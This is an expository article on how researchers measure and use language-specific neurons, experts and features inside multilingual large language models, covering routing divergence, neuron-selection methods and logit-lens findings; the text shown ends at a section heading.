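# Multilingual activation patterns in large language models: measuring them and using them

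## What is measured: neurons, experts and features inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A single model usually handles many languages with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When it processes French, many of its active units are also active for English, and some are not. Multilingual activation patterns are these similarities and differences between languages. To describe one language's pattern, researchers run the model on many tokens (words or pieces of words) in that language and record which units are active, how often and how strongly.

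Researchers want to know how one network holds dozens of languages at once, but the work also has practical uses. Someone who knows which units go with Japanese can try to make a model answer in Japanese, train only those units, or remove the units that Japanese does not need. This requires access to the numbers inside the model. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, point out that outsiders cannot analyse closed systems such as ChatGPT this way. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

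### One token through one layer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers with the same design. For the token "chat" in the French sentence "le chat dort" ("the cat sleeps"), the model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. This initial vector would be the same if "chat" were the English word. Each layer then takes the vector as input and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, a notion that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that Qian and Scherrer (2026) study in *Language Defaults Before Content*, the residual stream is 2,560 numbers wide and runs through 34 layers.

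A layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves between tokens. The layer computes a query for "chat", and a key and a value for "chat" and every token before it. It compares the query with each key, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes into the result. The vector for "chat" can thus pick up the information that the previous word was "le", which strongly suggests that the text is French.

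The feed-forward part comes next and processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each position in the longer list is a neuron. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, or roughly 11,000 in each of its 32 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

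### The gated neuron

Older feed-forward layers had two weight matrices with a simple function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate. The gains in prediction were modest but consistent, and Shazeer offered no explanation for them beyond "divine benevolence". One version, SwiGLU, has since become standard: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Its formula is:

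FFN(x) = (SiLU(x · W_gate) ⊗ (x · W_up)) · W_down

Here x is the residual-stream vector after rescaling, the three W's are learned matrices, and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU, which Shazeer calls Swish, is the function z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0 and 1. It returns almost z when z is large and positive, and almost zero when z is very negative. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

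Suppose that, for one token, a neuron's column of W_gate produces 2.0 and its column of W_up, the up-projection, produces −0.5. Since σ(2.0) is about 0.88, SiLU gives a gate activation of about 1.76. Multiplying this by −0.5 gives a gated product of about −0.88. The layer then multiplies the neuron's row of W_down, the down-projection, by −0.88 and adds the result to the residual stream. So the same neuron, on the same token, is "on" at the gate and negative at the product. If the gate input is −1.0 instead, the gate activation is about −0.27, and the same −0.5 turns this into a gated product of about +0.13.

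Researchers measure neuron activation at different points. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as activated when its gate activation is above zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Babel*, use the gated products, the values just before the down-projection. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3 3B, pooled over seven languages, about 25% of gate activations are positive, compared with about 50% of gated products. Counting how often a neuron is above zero can therefore separate languages when applied to gate activations, but gives nearly the same result for every language when applied to gated products.

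The sign of the gated product is also arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that flipping the signs of a neuron's up-projection weights and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged, so training could produce either sign for the same behaviour. The size of the product is still meaningful, and the product, not the gate activation, reaches the residual stream.

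Researchers also define "neuron" differently. Kojima and colleagues give 1,359,872 neurons for the same Llama 2 model in which Tang and colleagues count 352,000. The larger figure probably includes the outputs of all seven weight matrices in each layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part, since these total exactly 42,496 per layer, which matches Kojima's count. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, define a neuron as any single row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, as a set of 2,000 neurons is 0.15% of Kojima's total and 0.57% of Tang's.

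### Experts and features

Mixture-of-experts models have units that are coarser than neurons and easier to record. These models replace a layer's single feed-forward block with several blocks, called experts. As Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, a small router computes one score per expert for each token, and only the K experts with the highest scores run. The layer then combines their outputs, usually as a weighted sum. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the router's weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and if K is 2 the token goes to the first two experts. Researchers can average these weights over a text, or count how often each expert is in the top K. Neither measure requires them to choose a threshold for what counts as active, because the router already selects the experts. However, training usually penalises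 uneven use of the experts, which leads to some redundancy between them.

Liu and colleagues also use the word "expert", but they mean a group of neurons with similar weights. They take an ordinary model after training and sort the neurons of each layer into 256 such groups. The model has no router trained to choose among these groups, so "neuron cluster" is a less confusing name for them.

Features are an attempt to get around a weakness of neurons, which is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives this as the reason why units for a single language are hard to isolate. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector h, it computes a list of strengths and then rebuilds the vector from them:

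a = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b_dec

The function f sets most of the strengths to zero. Each d is a learned direction, called a feature. The autoencoders that Qian and Scherrer use have tens of thousands of features or more, of which some hundreds are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as "this text is in Korean". The rebuilt vector ĥ never matches h exactly, and changing features cannot affect the part of h that the autoencoder failed to capture.

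### Scores, interventions and test sets

The most common measure of damage or improvement is how well the model predicts text. If the model assigns probability p to the correct next token, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) on that token is −log p. Perplexity is e raised to the average NLL. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 has an NLL of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same perplexity as if it spread its probability evenly over four tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and a rise of 1.0 in average NLL multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

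Perplexity is useful for comparing a model's performance in one language before and after a change, but it is a poor way to compare performance across languages. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B has a lower, and so better, perplexity on Hindi (3.51) than on English (6.89), although they also found the model almost unable to answer questions correctly in Hindi. The Hindi perplexity is probably low because Llama 2 splits Hindi into very short tokens, each of which is easy to guess.

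A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data, so the label depends partly on the model. According to figures collected by Kojima and colleagues, Chinese makes up 0.1% of the training data for Llama 2 and 16.2% for BLOOM, a model designed to be multilingual. English makes up 89.7% for Llama 2 and 30.0% for BLOOM.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of texts, so that its weights change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) describes earlier work that restricted LoRA updates to selected language neurons.

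Ablation, by contrast, tests units by switching some off and seeing what abilities the model loses. The simplest method sets their values to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, and this can itself disrupt the model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* therefore uses mean-patching, which replaces a neuron's value with its average over the other languages.

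Steering also changes values while the model runs, without changing the weights, but its aim is to produce a particular behaviour. Kojima and colleagues fix selected neurons at the values typical of the target language. Bandarkar and colleagues change the router's scores so that chosen experts run more often. Qian and Scherrer average the residual stream over each of two sets of translation prompts, subtract one average from the other, and add the resulting vector to the residual stream.

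To see whether such changes affect what a model can do, researchers mostly rely on a small group of multilingual test sets:

| Test | What it contains | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES | The same sentences in more than 200 languages, for translation | Not applicable |
| Belebele | 900 reading-comprehension questions per language, four options each | 25% |
| MGSM | 250 grade-school maths problems per language | Near 0% |
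| XNLI | Sentence pairs: does one follow from the other, contradict it, or neither? | 33% |
| XQuAD | Questions whose answers appear in a given passage | Near 0% |
| X-CSQA | Common-sense questions with five options | 20% |
| Global-MMLU | Exam questions from many school and professional subjects, four options each | 25% |

The passages in Belebele come from FLORES, so selecting units with FLORES text and then testing them on Belebele does not test them on new material.

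### Where the subject comes from

Before today's chatbots, researchers applied this idea to models built only to translate. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, found neurons that translation quality depended on and altered translations by changing their activations. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, scored neurons by their importance to each language pair and divided them up on that basis.

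Work on general-purpose language models appeared almost all at once in early 2024. In February, Liu and colleagues introduced the term "multilingual activation patterns" and mapped these patterns for nine languages. The clusters shared by all nine were mostly in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues reported language neurons the same month, and Kojima and colleagues did so in April. These three groups used very different methods. Tang and colleagues measured how often a neuron fires in each language, using a score they call language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Kojima and colleagues measured how well a neuron's average output separates one language from the rest, and Zhao and colleagues measured how much a layer's output changes when a neuron is removed.

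All three nonetheless found that a very small share of neurons has a large effect on a particular language, so it is hard to attribute the result to one group's definition of a neuron. However, the models varied less than the methods. Three of the four groups worked on Llama 2, and Zhao and colleagues worked on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of it.

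## Recording activations and mapping where languages differ

Researchers map a model's languages by comparing its activation patterns on text samples in each language. Any consistent difference between the samples will look like a difference between the languages, even if it comes from subject matter, alphabet or tokenization. Researchers therefore need to choose the text as carefully as they choose the unit.

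### Choosing the text and the model

Parallel text has the same sentences in every language. Bandarkar and colleagues use FLORES, a parallel dataset, so they can compare how a model processes a Bengali sentence and its English counterpart without a difference in topic affecting the result. But parallel text is scarce, and the FLORES development set has only about a thousand sentences. Translators also wrote the other versions from the English, so the Bengali may follow English more closely than ordinary Bengali does.

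The alternative is text that is only similar across languages, such as each language's own Wikipedia. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language from Wikipedia. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which compares methods for steering a model's output language, uses 10 million tokens per language from CulturaX, a large collection of cleaned web text. Liu and colleagues use 10,000 samples of up to 200 tokens each, or at most 2 million tokens. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses only 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia.

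Even the smallest of these samples is large enough to measure how often a neuron fires. If tokens were independent draws, 100,000 of them would estimate the frequency of a neuron that fires 5% of the time to within about 0.14 percentage points. But tokens from the same article are not independent, and 100,000 tokens come from perhaps a hundred encyclopedia articles. A larger sample mainly adds a wider range of topics.

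Equal amounts of text are also hard to define. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) cut their text to 500 megabytes for each of 21 languages. The usual encoding uses three bytes for a Hindi or Tibetan character and one for an English letter, so their Hindi sample contains well under half as many characters as their English one.

If the texts in each language aren't matched, neurons that seem to respond to a language may be responding to topic. For example, the Indonesian Wikipedia has more articles about Indonesia than the French one does. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a version of this problem by using the same kind of entropy score to select neurons for languages and for cultures. The two sets overlapped somewhat but were largely separable. So most language neurons that researchers find in unmatched text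 probably don't just respond to topic, but some may.

Researchers must also choose between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned one, which its developers have trained further to follow requests. Tang and colleagues mostly use base models, as do Liu and colleagues, to exclude the effects of later training. *CLaS-Bench* uses only instruction-tuned models, because it scores their answers to questions.

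### Separating language from script and tokenisation

Frequency measures can confuse a language with its script. A neuron that fires on Japanese characters will fire for little besides Japanese, so any frequency measure will class it as a Japanese neuron, even if it would not fire for the same sentence in Latin letters. Tokenisation makes this problem worse. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep an English word whole and cut a Hindi word into single characters. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) notes that Llama 2 has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A neuron that responds to very short tokens would then look like a Hindi neuron.

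Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated script from language by romanising text, or rewriting it in Latin letters. They ran parallel sentences from FLORES+, an extension of FLORES, through a standard transliteration program. Where possible they made two romanised versions, one with accents and similar marks and one without. They then used LAPE to select language neurons separately for the original and the romanised text. They compared sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Most of the reported results are for Llama 3.2 1B.

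Across languages written in non-Latin scripts, the sets of neurons for original and romanised text typically had a similarity below 0.3. If these neurons represented the language itself, the two sets would be nearly the same. The similarity between romanised text and English was close to zero, so the model does not process romanised Hindi as a kind of English. Even the two romanised versions of Hindi had largely different neurons.

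Two sets of 100 neurons have a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 when they share about 46 neurons, so the paper's description of the sets as "near-disjoint" fits its lower values better than its higher ones. A second experiment by the same team shows that the drop in similarity when the script changes is not just noise in the selection. The team shuffled the words within each sentence, which disrupts the grammar but keeps the script and the words. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Korean, the similarity between normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7, which corresponds to about 82 shared neurons out of 100.

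Verma and colleagues found the same separation in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which can translate romanised text reasonably well. This suggests that the separation is not just due to a small model failing to understand romanised text. Their test cannot distinguish the effect of script from that of tokenisation, because romanising a sentence also changes how it splits into tokens. LAPE also picks out only the most selective neurons, which are the most likely to depend on the surface form of the text.

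In the rest of the model, activations for two scripts of one language may be much more alike. Bandarkar and colleagues compared the use of all experts in a layer and found that standard and romanised Arabic diverged much less than unrelated languages did, even in the middle layers. Verma and colleagues also saw overlap rise modestly in the middle of Llama 3.2 1B, to about 0.3 around layer 9. They used linear probes, simple models that predict a property of the language from the activations, and found that the neurons shared by the original and romanised texts carried the most information about a language's ancestry, grammar and sounds.

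*The Latin Substrate* also reports that two scripts of the same language become steadily easier to tell apart in successive layers, and that a single steering direction can switch the script of the output while largely preserving its meaning. So in practice, a "Hindi neuron" is usually a neuron for Hindi in its normal script. Finding one is enough for controlling or pruning a model that handles ordinary Hindi text, but it is weak evidence that the model has a unit for Hindi regardless of script.

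### Heatmaps of neuron clusters

Liu and colleagues set out to show a whole model in one picture. Llama 2 7B has too many neurons to plot individually, so they plotted clusters of neurons, with 256 clusters per layer and 43 neurons in each. They grouped the neurons by their up-projection weights, assuming that neurons with similar weights respond to similar inputs.

For every token, they add up the gated products of the neurons in each cluster to get the cluster's score. The typical size of activations differs between layers, so they normalise each score by subtracting the layer's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. A cluster that scores 5 in a layer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a normalised score of 2. They then rank all the clusters in the model together and count the top 800 of 8,192 as active for that token, or the top 2,000 of 20,480 in the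 70-billion-weight model. A cluster's activation frequency is the share of tokens for which it is active, and the heatmap shows this frequency for all 256 clusters in every layer.

The average activation frequency is 9.8% in every language, because the number of active clusters per token is fixed. A heatmap can therefore show where activity is concentrated, but not whether total activity differs between languages. The scores also keep the arbitrary sign of the gated products, so a cluster with large negative products counts as inactive even though it changes the residual stream as much as one with large positive products.

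The team applied the method to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, using English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali, Urdu, Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. In the Llama models, clusters in the early and middle layers are active with fairly similar frequency. Beyond a certain depth, most clusters are rarely active and a few are active very often. In Mistral's middle layers, frequencies are generally low, which means that few clusters score far above the rest of their layer. Liu and colleagues describe this as a low level of activation, but normalisation sets the average score of every layer to zero, so low frequencies cannot mean that activations there are small.

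These broad features are in the same place for all nine languages, but clusters in the early and middle layers are active considerably more often for Bengali, Urdu and Hindi than for English, French, Portuguese and Spanish.

#### Similarity between languages

Liu and colleagues compared whole heatmaps using Euclidean distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) and correlation. In all the models, the heatmaps for the Romance languages (French, Spanish and Portuguese) resemble one another, and so do those for the Indic languages (Bengali, Urdu and Hindi). The two groups differ strongly. English is closer to the Romance group, and Arabic is closer to the Indic group.

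The researchers conclude that activation patterns follow language families, and that alphabets and surface similarities may also play a part. Ancestry alone cannot explain the grouping, because Arabic is unrelated to Hindi, while French is distantly related to it. Liu and colleagues point to loanwords and to Urdu's use of a modified Arabic alphabet. Tokenisation and training data may also contribute, since Arabic and the Indic languages all have non-Latin scripts and little text in the training data, and a tokeniser built mostly for English splits them into small pieces. But the grouping also appears in Llama 3, which has a different tokeniser with a much larger vocabulary, so one tokeniser's details cannot be the whole cause.

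Studies of individual neurons give examples of both influences, language relatedness and shared script. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons that Swedish and Danish share, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250. Both pairs are closely related and use nearly the same alphabet, so either influence could explain the overlap. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated but have many characters in common. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons for these two languages overlap, which suggests that shared characters can be enough to produce overlap.

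The number of neurons attributed to a language also depends on which other languages are in the study, because LAPE favours neurons that fire for only one or two languages. The sample used by Gurgurov and colleagues includes Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a neuron that fires for all six gets a poor score. Tibetan has no close relative in the sample, and no other language there uses its script. They count 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, more than for the languages in Latin script, and suggest that complex scripts need more dedicated neurons. However, a sample with several languages in Tibetan script might well give a much lower count for Tibetan.

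#### Shared clusters and instruction tuning

Liu and colleagues call a cluster high-frequency for a language if it is active on at least 5% of tokens, and shared if it is high-frequency for all nine languages. In Llama 2 7B, shared clusters are dense from about layer 2 to layer 26 and sparse elsewhere. The other models show a similar pattern, including Mistral despite its pale band. The researchers infer that the middle layers process knowledge and concepts that do not depend on the language.

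The 5% threshold is about half the average frequency, and most clusters reach it (77% for English and 67% for Bengali in Llama 2 7B). In the deep layers of the Llama models, a few clusters account for most of the activity, so fewer can reach the threshold in any language. The number shared by all nine languages would therefore fall there even if every language used the same clusters. A fairer measure would be the share of a layer's high-frequency clusters that are high-frequency in every language. The routing studies below compare whole distributions, which avoids this problem, and they also find the most sharing in the middle layers.

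Liu and colleagues then repeated the measurements on the instruction-tuned versions of all four models, using the same clusters. In every model and every language, the frequencies changed far more in the last layer than in any other layer, with some clusters becoming more active and others less. A map of a base model is therefore a reasonable guide to its tuned version, except in the last layer.

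### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

The router in a mixture-of-experts model already assigns every token to experts, so researchers do not need to construct clusters. Bandarkar and colleagues ran four such models (OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B) on FLORES sentences in English and 12 other languages.

A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so the team could not compare routing token by token. They average the router's weights over all the tokens of a sentence instead, which gives one distribution q over the experts in a layer. They then compare the distribution for each sentence with the one for its English counterpart, and average over all N sentence pairs:

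Div(language, layer) = (1/N) · Σᵢ D(qᵢ^English, qᵢ^language)

D is a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are by comparing each with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ P · log(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q · log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose a layer has four experts. The router gives them average weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for an English sentence, and 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for its translation. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is about 0.37. It would be 0 if the weights were identical and 1 if the two sentences had no expert in common. Bandarkar and colleagues also adjust for entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its weights, because entropy falls from layer to layer and would otherwise distort comparisons between early and late layers.

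The divergence from English follows a U-shaped curve across the layers, high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. The curve is clearest in Qwen3. In GPT-OSS the divergence is higher at the start than at the end, while in the other models it is higher at the end. Phi-3.5-MoE fits the pattern only if its first two layers are excluded, because its first layer sends text in every language to the same few experts. Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain this. OLMoE, which was trained on English, shows the U for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages.

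Because the texts are parallel, differences in topic cannot produce this curve. The team also compared general English text with English text about mathematics and medicine. There the curve was reversed, with the largest differences in the middle layers, though the effect was weaker. They then looked for specialised experts, which are active on a much larger share of tokens in one kind of text than in general English text. When they required a difference of at least 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models specialised both in a non-English language and in mathematics or medicine.

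#### Does similar routing go with better performance?

Bandarkar and colleagues found that in the middle layers, languages a model understands better, as measured by accuracy on Belebele, have routing closer to English. In OLMoE, the correlation between accuracy and routing divergence from English is between −0.95 and −0.80 in every middle layer. In GPT-OSS it is weaker, between −0.60 and −0.40, and the other two models fall in between. The routing for Bambara, a West African language on which all four models perform close to chance, stays far from English at every depth.

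With only 12 languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and most of the range for GPT-OSS falls short of that. The figure for OLMoE may depend heavily on the few languages that this English-trained model can read at all. Having more training text in a language could also both improve accuracy and bring routing closer to English, without either affecting the other. The team considered another possible common cause, similarity to English, and found that it accounts for only a small part of the pattern. Their attempts to steer the router test cause and effect more directly.

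#### Entropy and consistency

The entropy of one token's router weights is −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the weight given to each expert. It is 3 if the router spreads its weight equally over eight experts and 0 if it gives everything to one. Bandarkar and colleagues found that entropy decreases with depth for every language, but much faster for languages other than English. In OLMoE, entropy for these languages also drops sharply in the last layer. This is probably because only a few experts specialise in producing non-English text, so the router has fewer plausible choices.

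They also drew 500 random pairs of tokens from each sentence and computed the Jaccard similarity between the two tokens' sets of active experts. Tokens in the same sentence use more similar experts in other languages than in English, particularly in the last layers, and the lowest-resource languages have the most uniform routing. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the penalty for uneven use of experts forces a model trained mostly on English to spread English over many experts, leaving few for other languages. Tokenisation may also contribute, because short fragments of words are more alike than whole words.

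*Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) computes entropy differently. It averages OLMoE's router weights over all the text in a language, then computes a single entropy from the average. If the router sends half of a language's tokens entirely to one expert and the other half entirely to another, the average entropy per token is 0, but the entropy of the average is 1. The per-token figure describes how concentrated the router's weights are on each token, and the entropy of the average describes how many experts the router uses for the language overall.

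#### Exclusive experts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, counted how often the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B selects each expert, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues average the router's weights. Both found that routing is most similar across languages in the middle layers, so this pattern does not depend on the choice between weights and counts. The agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of text, because Chen, Cai and colleagues used Belebele, whose passages come from FLORES. Languages from the same family or with similar scripts also have similar routing, for example Russian and Ukrainian, or Chinese and Japanese.

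They also counted the experts exclusive to each language. For each language and layer, they took the experts that the router selected most often. They divided each expert's selection frequency in that language by the sum of its frequencies in all the languages, and called the expert exclusive to that language if the result exceeded a threshold. For example, an expert that the router selects for 30% of Swahili tokens and for 2% of tokens in each of nine other languages has a Swahili share of 0.30/0.48, or about 63%.

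English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, have the most exclusive experts. German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic have very few, although the model handles them well. Swahili and Bengali have more, and the model handles them worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that languages with plenty of training text do well by using shared experts, and that low-resource languages rely on their own experts because they are poorly connected to the shared ones.

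The choice of languages could produce part of this result. The sample includes both French and Spanish, and an expert used for both is exclusive to neither, while Swahili and Bengali have no close relatives in the sample. But Korean and Arabic have none either, so this cannot be the full explanation unless those two differ from the rest of their group. The published averages cover whole groups, so they don't show whether Korean and Arabic differ.

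Blocking the exclusive experts gives better evidence that low-resource languages depend on them. When Chen and colleagues blocked Swahili's exclusive experts in the early layers, its accuracy on the MGSM maths problems fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking them in the late layers reduced it to 20.4%, and in the middle layers only to 48.0%. English has far more exclusive experts, yet blocking them never lowered its accuracy of 92.8% by more than 0.8 points. Having many exclusive experts is therefore not a sign that a language depends on them, and English apparently has enough other experts to compensate.

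Dense models, which have no experts, show a similar pattern for some low-resource languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) finds very high shares of language neurons for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in certain models. But English has the fewest language neurons in every model, the opposite of its position in models with experts. Tang and colleagues likewise count 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages.

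The penalty for uneven use of experts may explain this contrast, since dense models are trained without one and nothing pushes them to divide English among specialised units. The number of English neurons found also depends on the method. LAPE measures only how often a gate activation is positive, so it can miss neurons that react to English with a distinctly negative value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares full distributions of values and finds 188 neurons for English alone in Llama 3.1 8B, where LAPE finds 61. But it also finds 780 for French, so English still has comparatively few.

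### Language neurons by layer

Tang and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B on translations of the same questions, took one vector for each text at every layer, and averaged the vectors' similarity over all pairs of languages. The similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, and then gradually falls to a low value. They also counted the language neurons in each layer. This count instead falls and then rises, from about 7,000 in the second layer to roughly 100 in each of layers 5 to 47 and more than 1,000 in each of the last four.

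*CLaS-Bench* reports different patterns for both language neurons and language vectors in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons become much more numerous from layer 16 on and cluster in layers 24 to 28, with no large group at the start. Each vector is the average of the residual stream over many tokens of one language. The similarity between these vectors falls steadily through the model and is lowest in layers 22 to 32.

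The two vector results are compatible because they measure different things. Tang and colleagues compare translations of one text, so the similarity they measure rises as the model's representations come to reflect the shared meaning. The other result compares averages over millions of unrelated tokens, in which the meaning of individual sentences largely cancels out. Two languages can have similar averages in the early layers while translations of the same sentence are still far apart, so *CLaS-Bench* goes too far in concluding that early layers encode language-agnostic features. The first layer also receives token vectors, which are mostly different for Japanese and German because the two languages share few tokens.

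The disagreement about neurons is harder to explain, because both studies select them with LAPE. The studies differ in the model, whether it is base or instruction-tuned, the number of languages (seven and 32), and the text. Other published counts help separate these factors. The shares below come from adding up the counts for each layer. In the rows for Tang and colleagues, a neuron counts once for every language it belongs to.

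| Model | Source of the counts | Languages | Share in first two layers | Share in second half of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Tang and colleagues | 7 | 26% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tang and colleagues | 7 | 22% | 66% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Tang and colleagues | 6 | 0% | over 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | 7 | 1% | 91% |
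| SmolLM3 3B | *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | 7 | 1% | 84% |

The set of languages does not cause the difference, because the Llama 3.1 row uses LAPE with the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues and still has almost none of the neurons in the first two layers. That row is for the base model, which rules out instruction tuning as well. Gurgurov and colleagues also used the base model, but with 21 languages, and found most of the neurons in layers 17 to 28. Model size is not the cause either, because the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 have nearly the same shares.

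Most of the difference seems to come from the model. Tang and colleagues applied the same method to BLOOM, with the same kind of text, and found no group of language neurons in the first layers. The large early group is thus a feature of Llama 2, not of language models in general. It is also smaller than the usual description of "first and last layers" suggests, because about two thirds of Llama 2's language neurons are in the second half of the model.

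LAPE could distort such counts because it discards neurons that do not fire often enough in any language, using a single threshold for the whole model. In Llama 2 70B, a neuron must fire on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language. A layer whose neurons respond to a few particular words would contribute almost nothing, however language-specific those neurons were. This does not seem to change the outcome for Llama 3.1 8B, since the distribution-aware method, which has no such threshold, places 93% of its single-language neurons in the second half of the model.

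None of these studies tests why Llama 2 differs, but its tokeniser is a plausible cause. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Llama 3.1 and 250,000 for BLOOM. A model with a small vocabulary receives many short fragments that could belong to several languages, so its first layers may have to identify the language. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, Vietnamese has 274 neurons and French has 220, while Chinese and Japanese, whose characters are easier to link to a language, have 108 and 109. Llama 2 70B fits this explanation less well, since Japanese has the second-highest count in the layer with most of the early neurons. Settling the question would require training the same model twice on the same text, with a small and a large vocabulary, and counting the neurons again.

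## Finding out what the shared middle layers hold

A multilingual model uses much the same neurons and experts for every language in its middle layers, but this overlap does not show what those layers represent. They may hold concepts that belong to no language, so that "flower" and "fleur" produce nearly the same vector. They may represent text in English, with the early layers translating into it and the last layers translating out of it. Or they may hold concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The answer matters because a model that works in English may apply English assumptions to a question asked in Japanese.

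### The logit lens

To predict a token, a model multiplies the last layer's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit. Since the residual stream has the same width throughout the model, researchers can also multiply the vector from any earlier layer by this matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this method, the logit lens, in 2020. It shows roughly which token the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

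*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to all three sizes of Llama 2. The researchers needed prompts with an obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. In their main task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. The answer, 花, and its English equivalent, "flower", are both single tokens in Llama 2, so the researchers could read off the probability of each at every layer. They used 139 Chinese words of this kind and repeated the experiments with German, French and Russian.

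In the first half of the model, neither word has a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rises sharply, although the prompt contains no English, and the Chinese word overtakes it only near the end. In the 70-billion-weight model, which has 80 layers, the decoded probabilities are spread almost evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40. English dominates from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese from layer 71. A fill-in-the-blank task gave the same pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

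Wendler and colleagues favour the third possibility, a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, and did not conclude that Llama 2 translates everything into English. They also measured how closely each vector aligns with the output tokens in general, on a scale where the tokens themselves average 100%. The vectors score about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end. Much of a middle-layer vector therefore points in directions that the logit lens cannot detect, and later layers may still use the information in them.

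### The case for English

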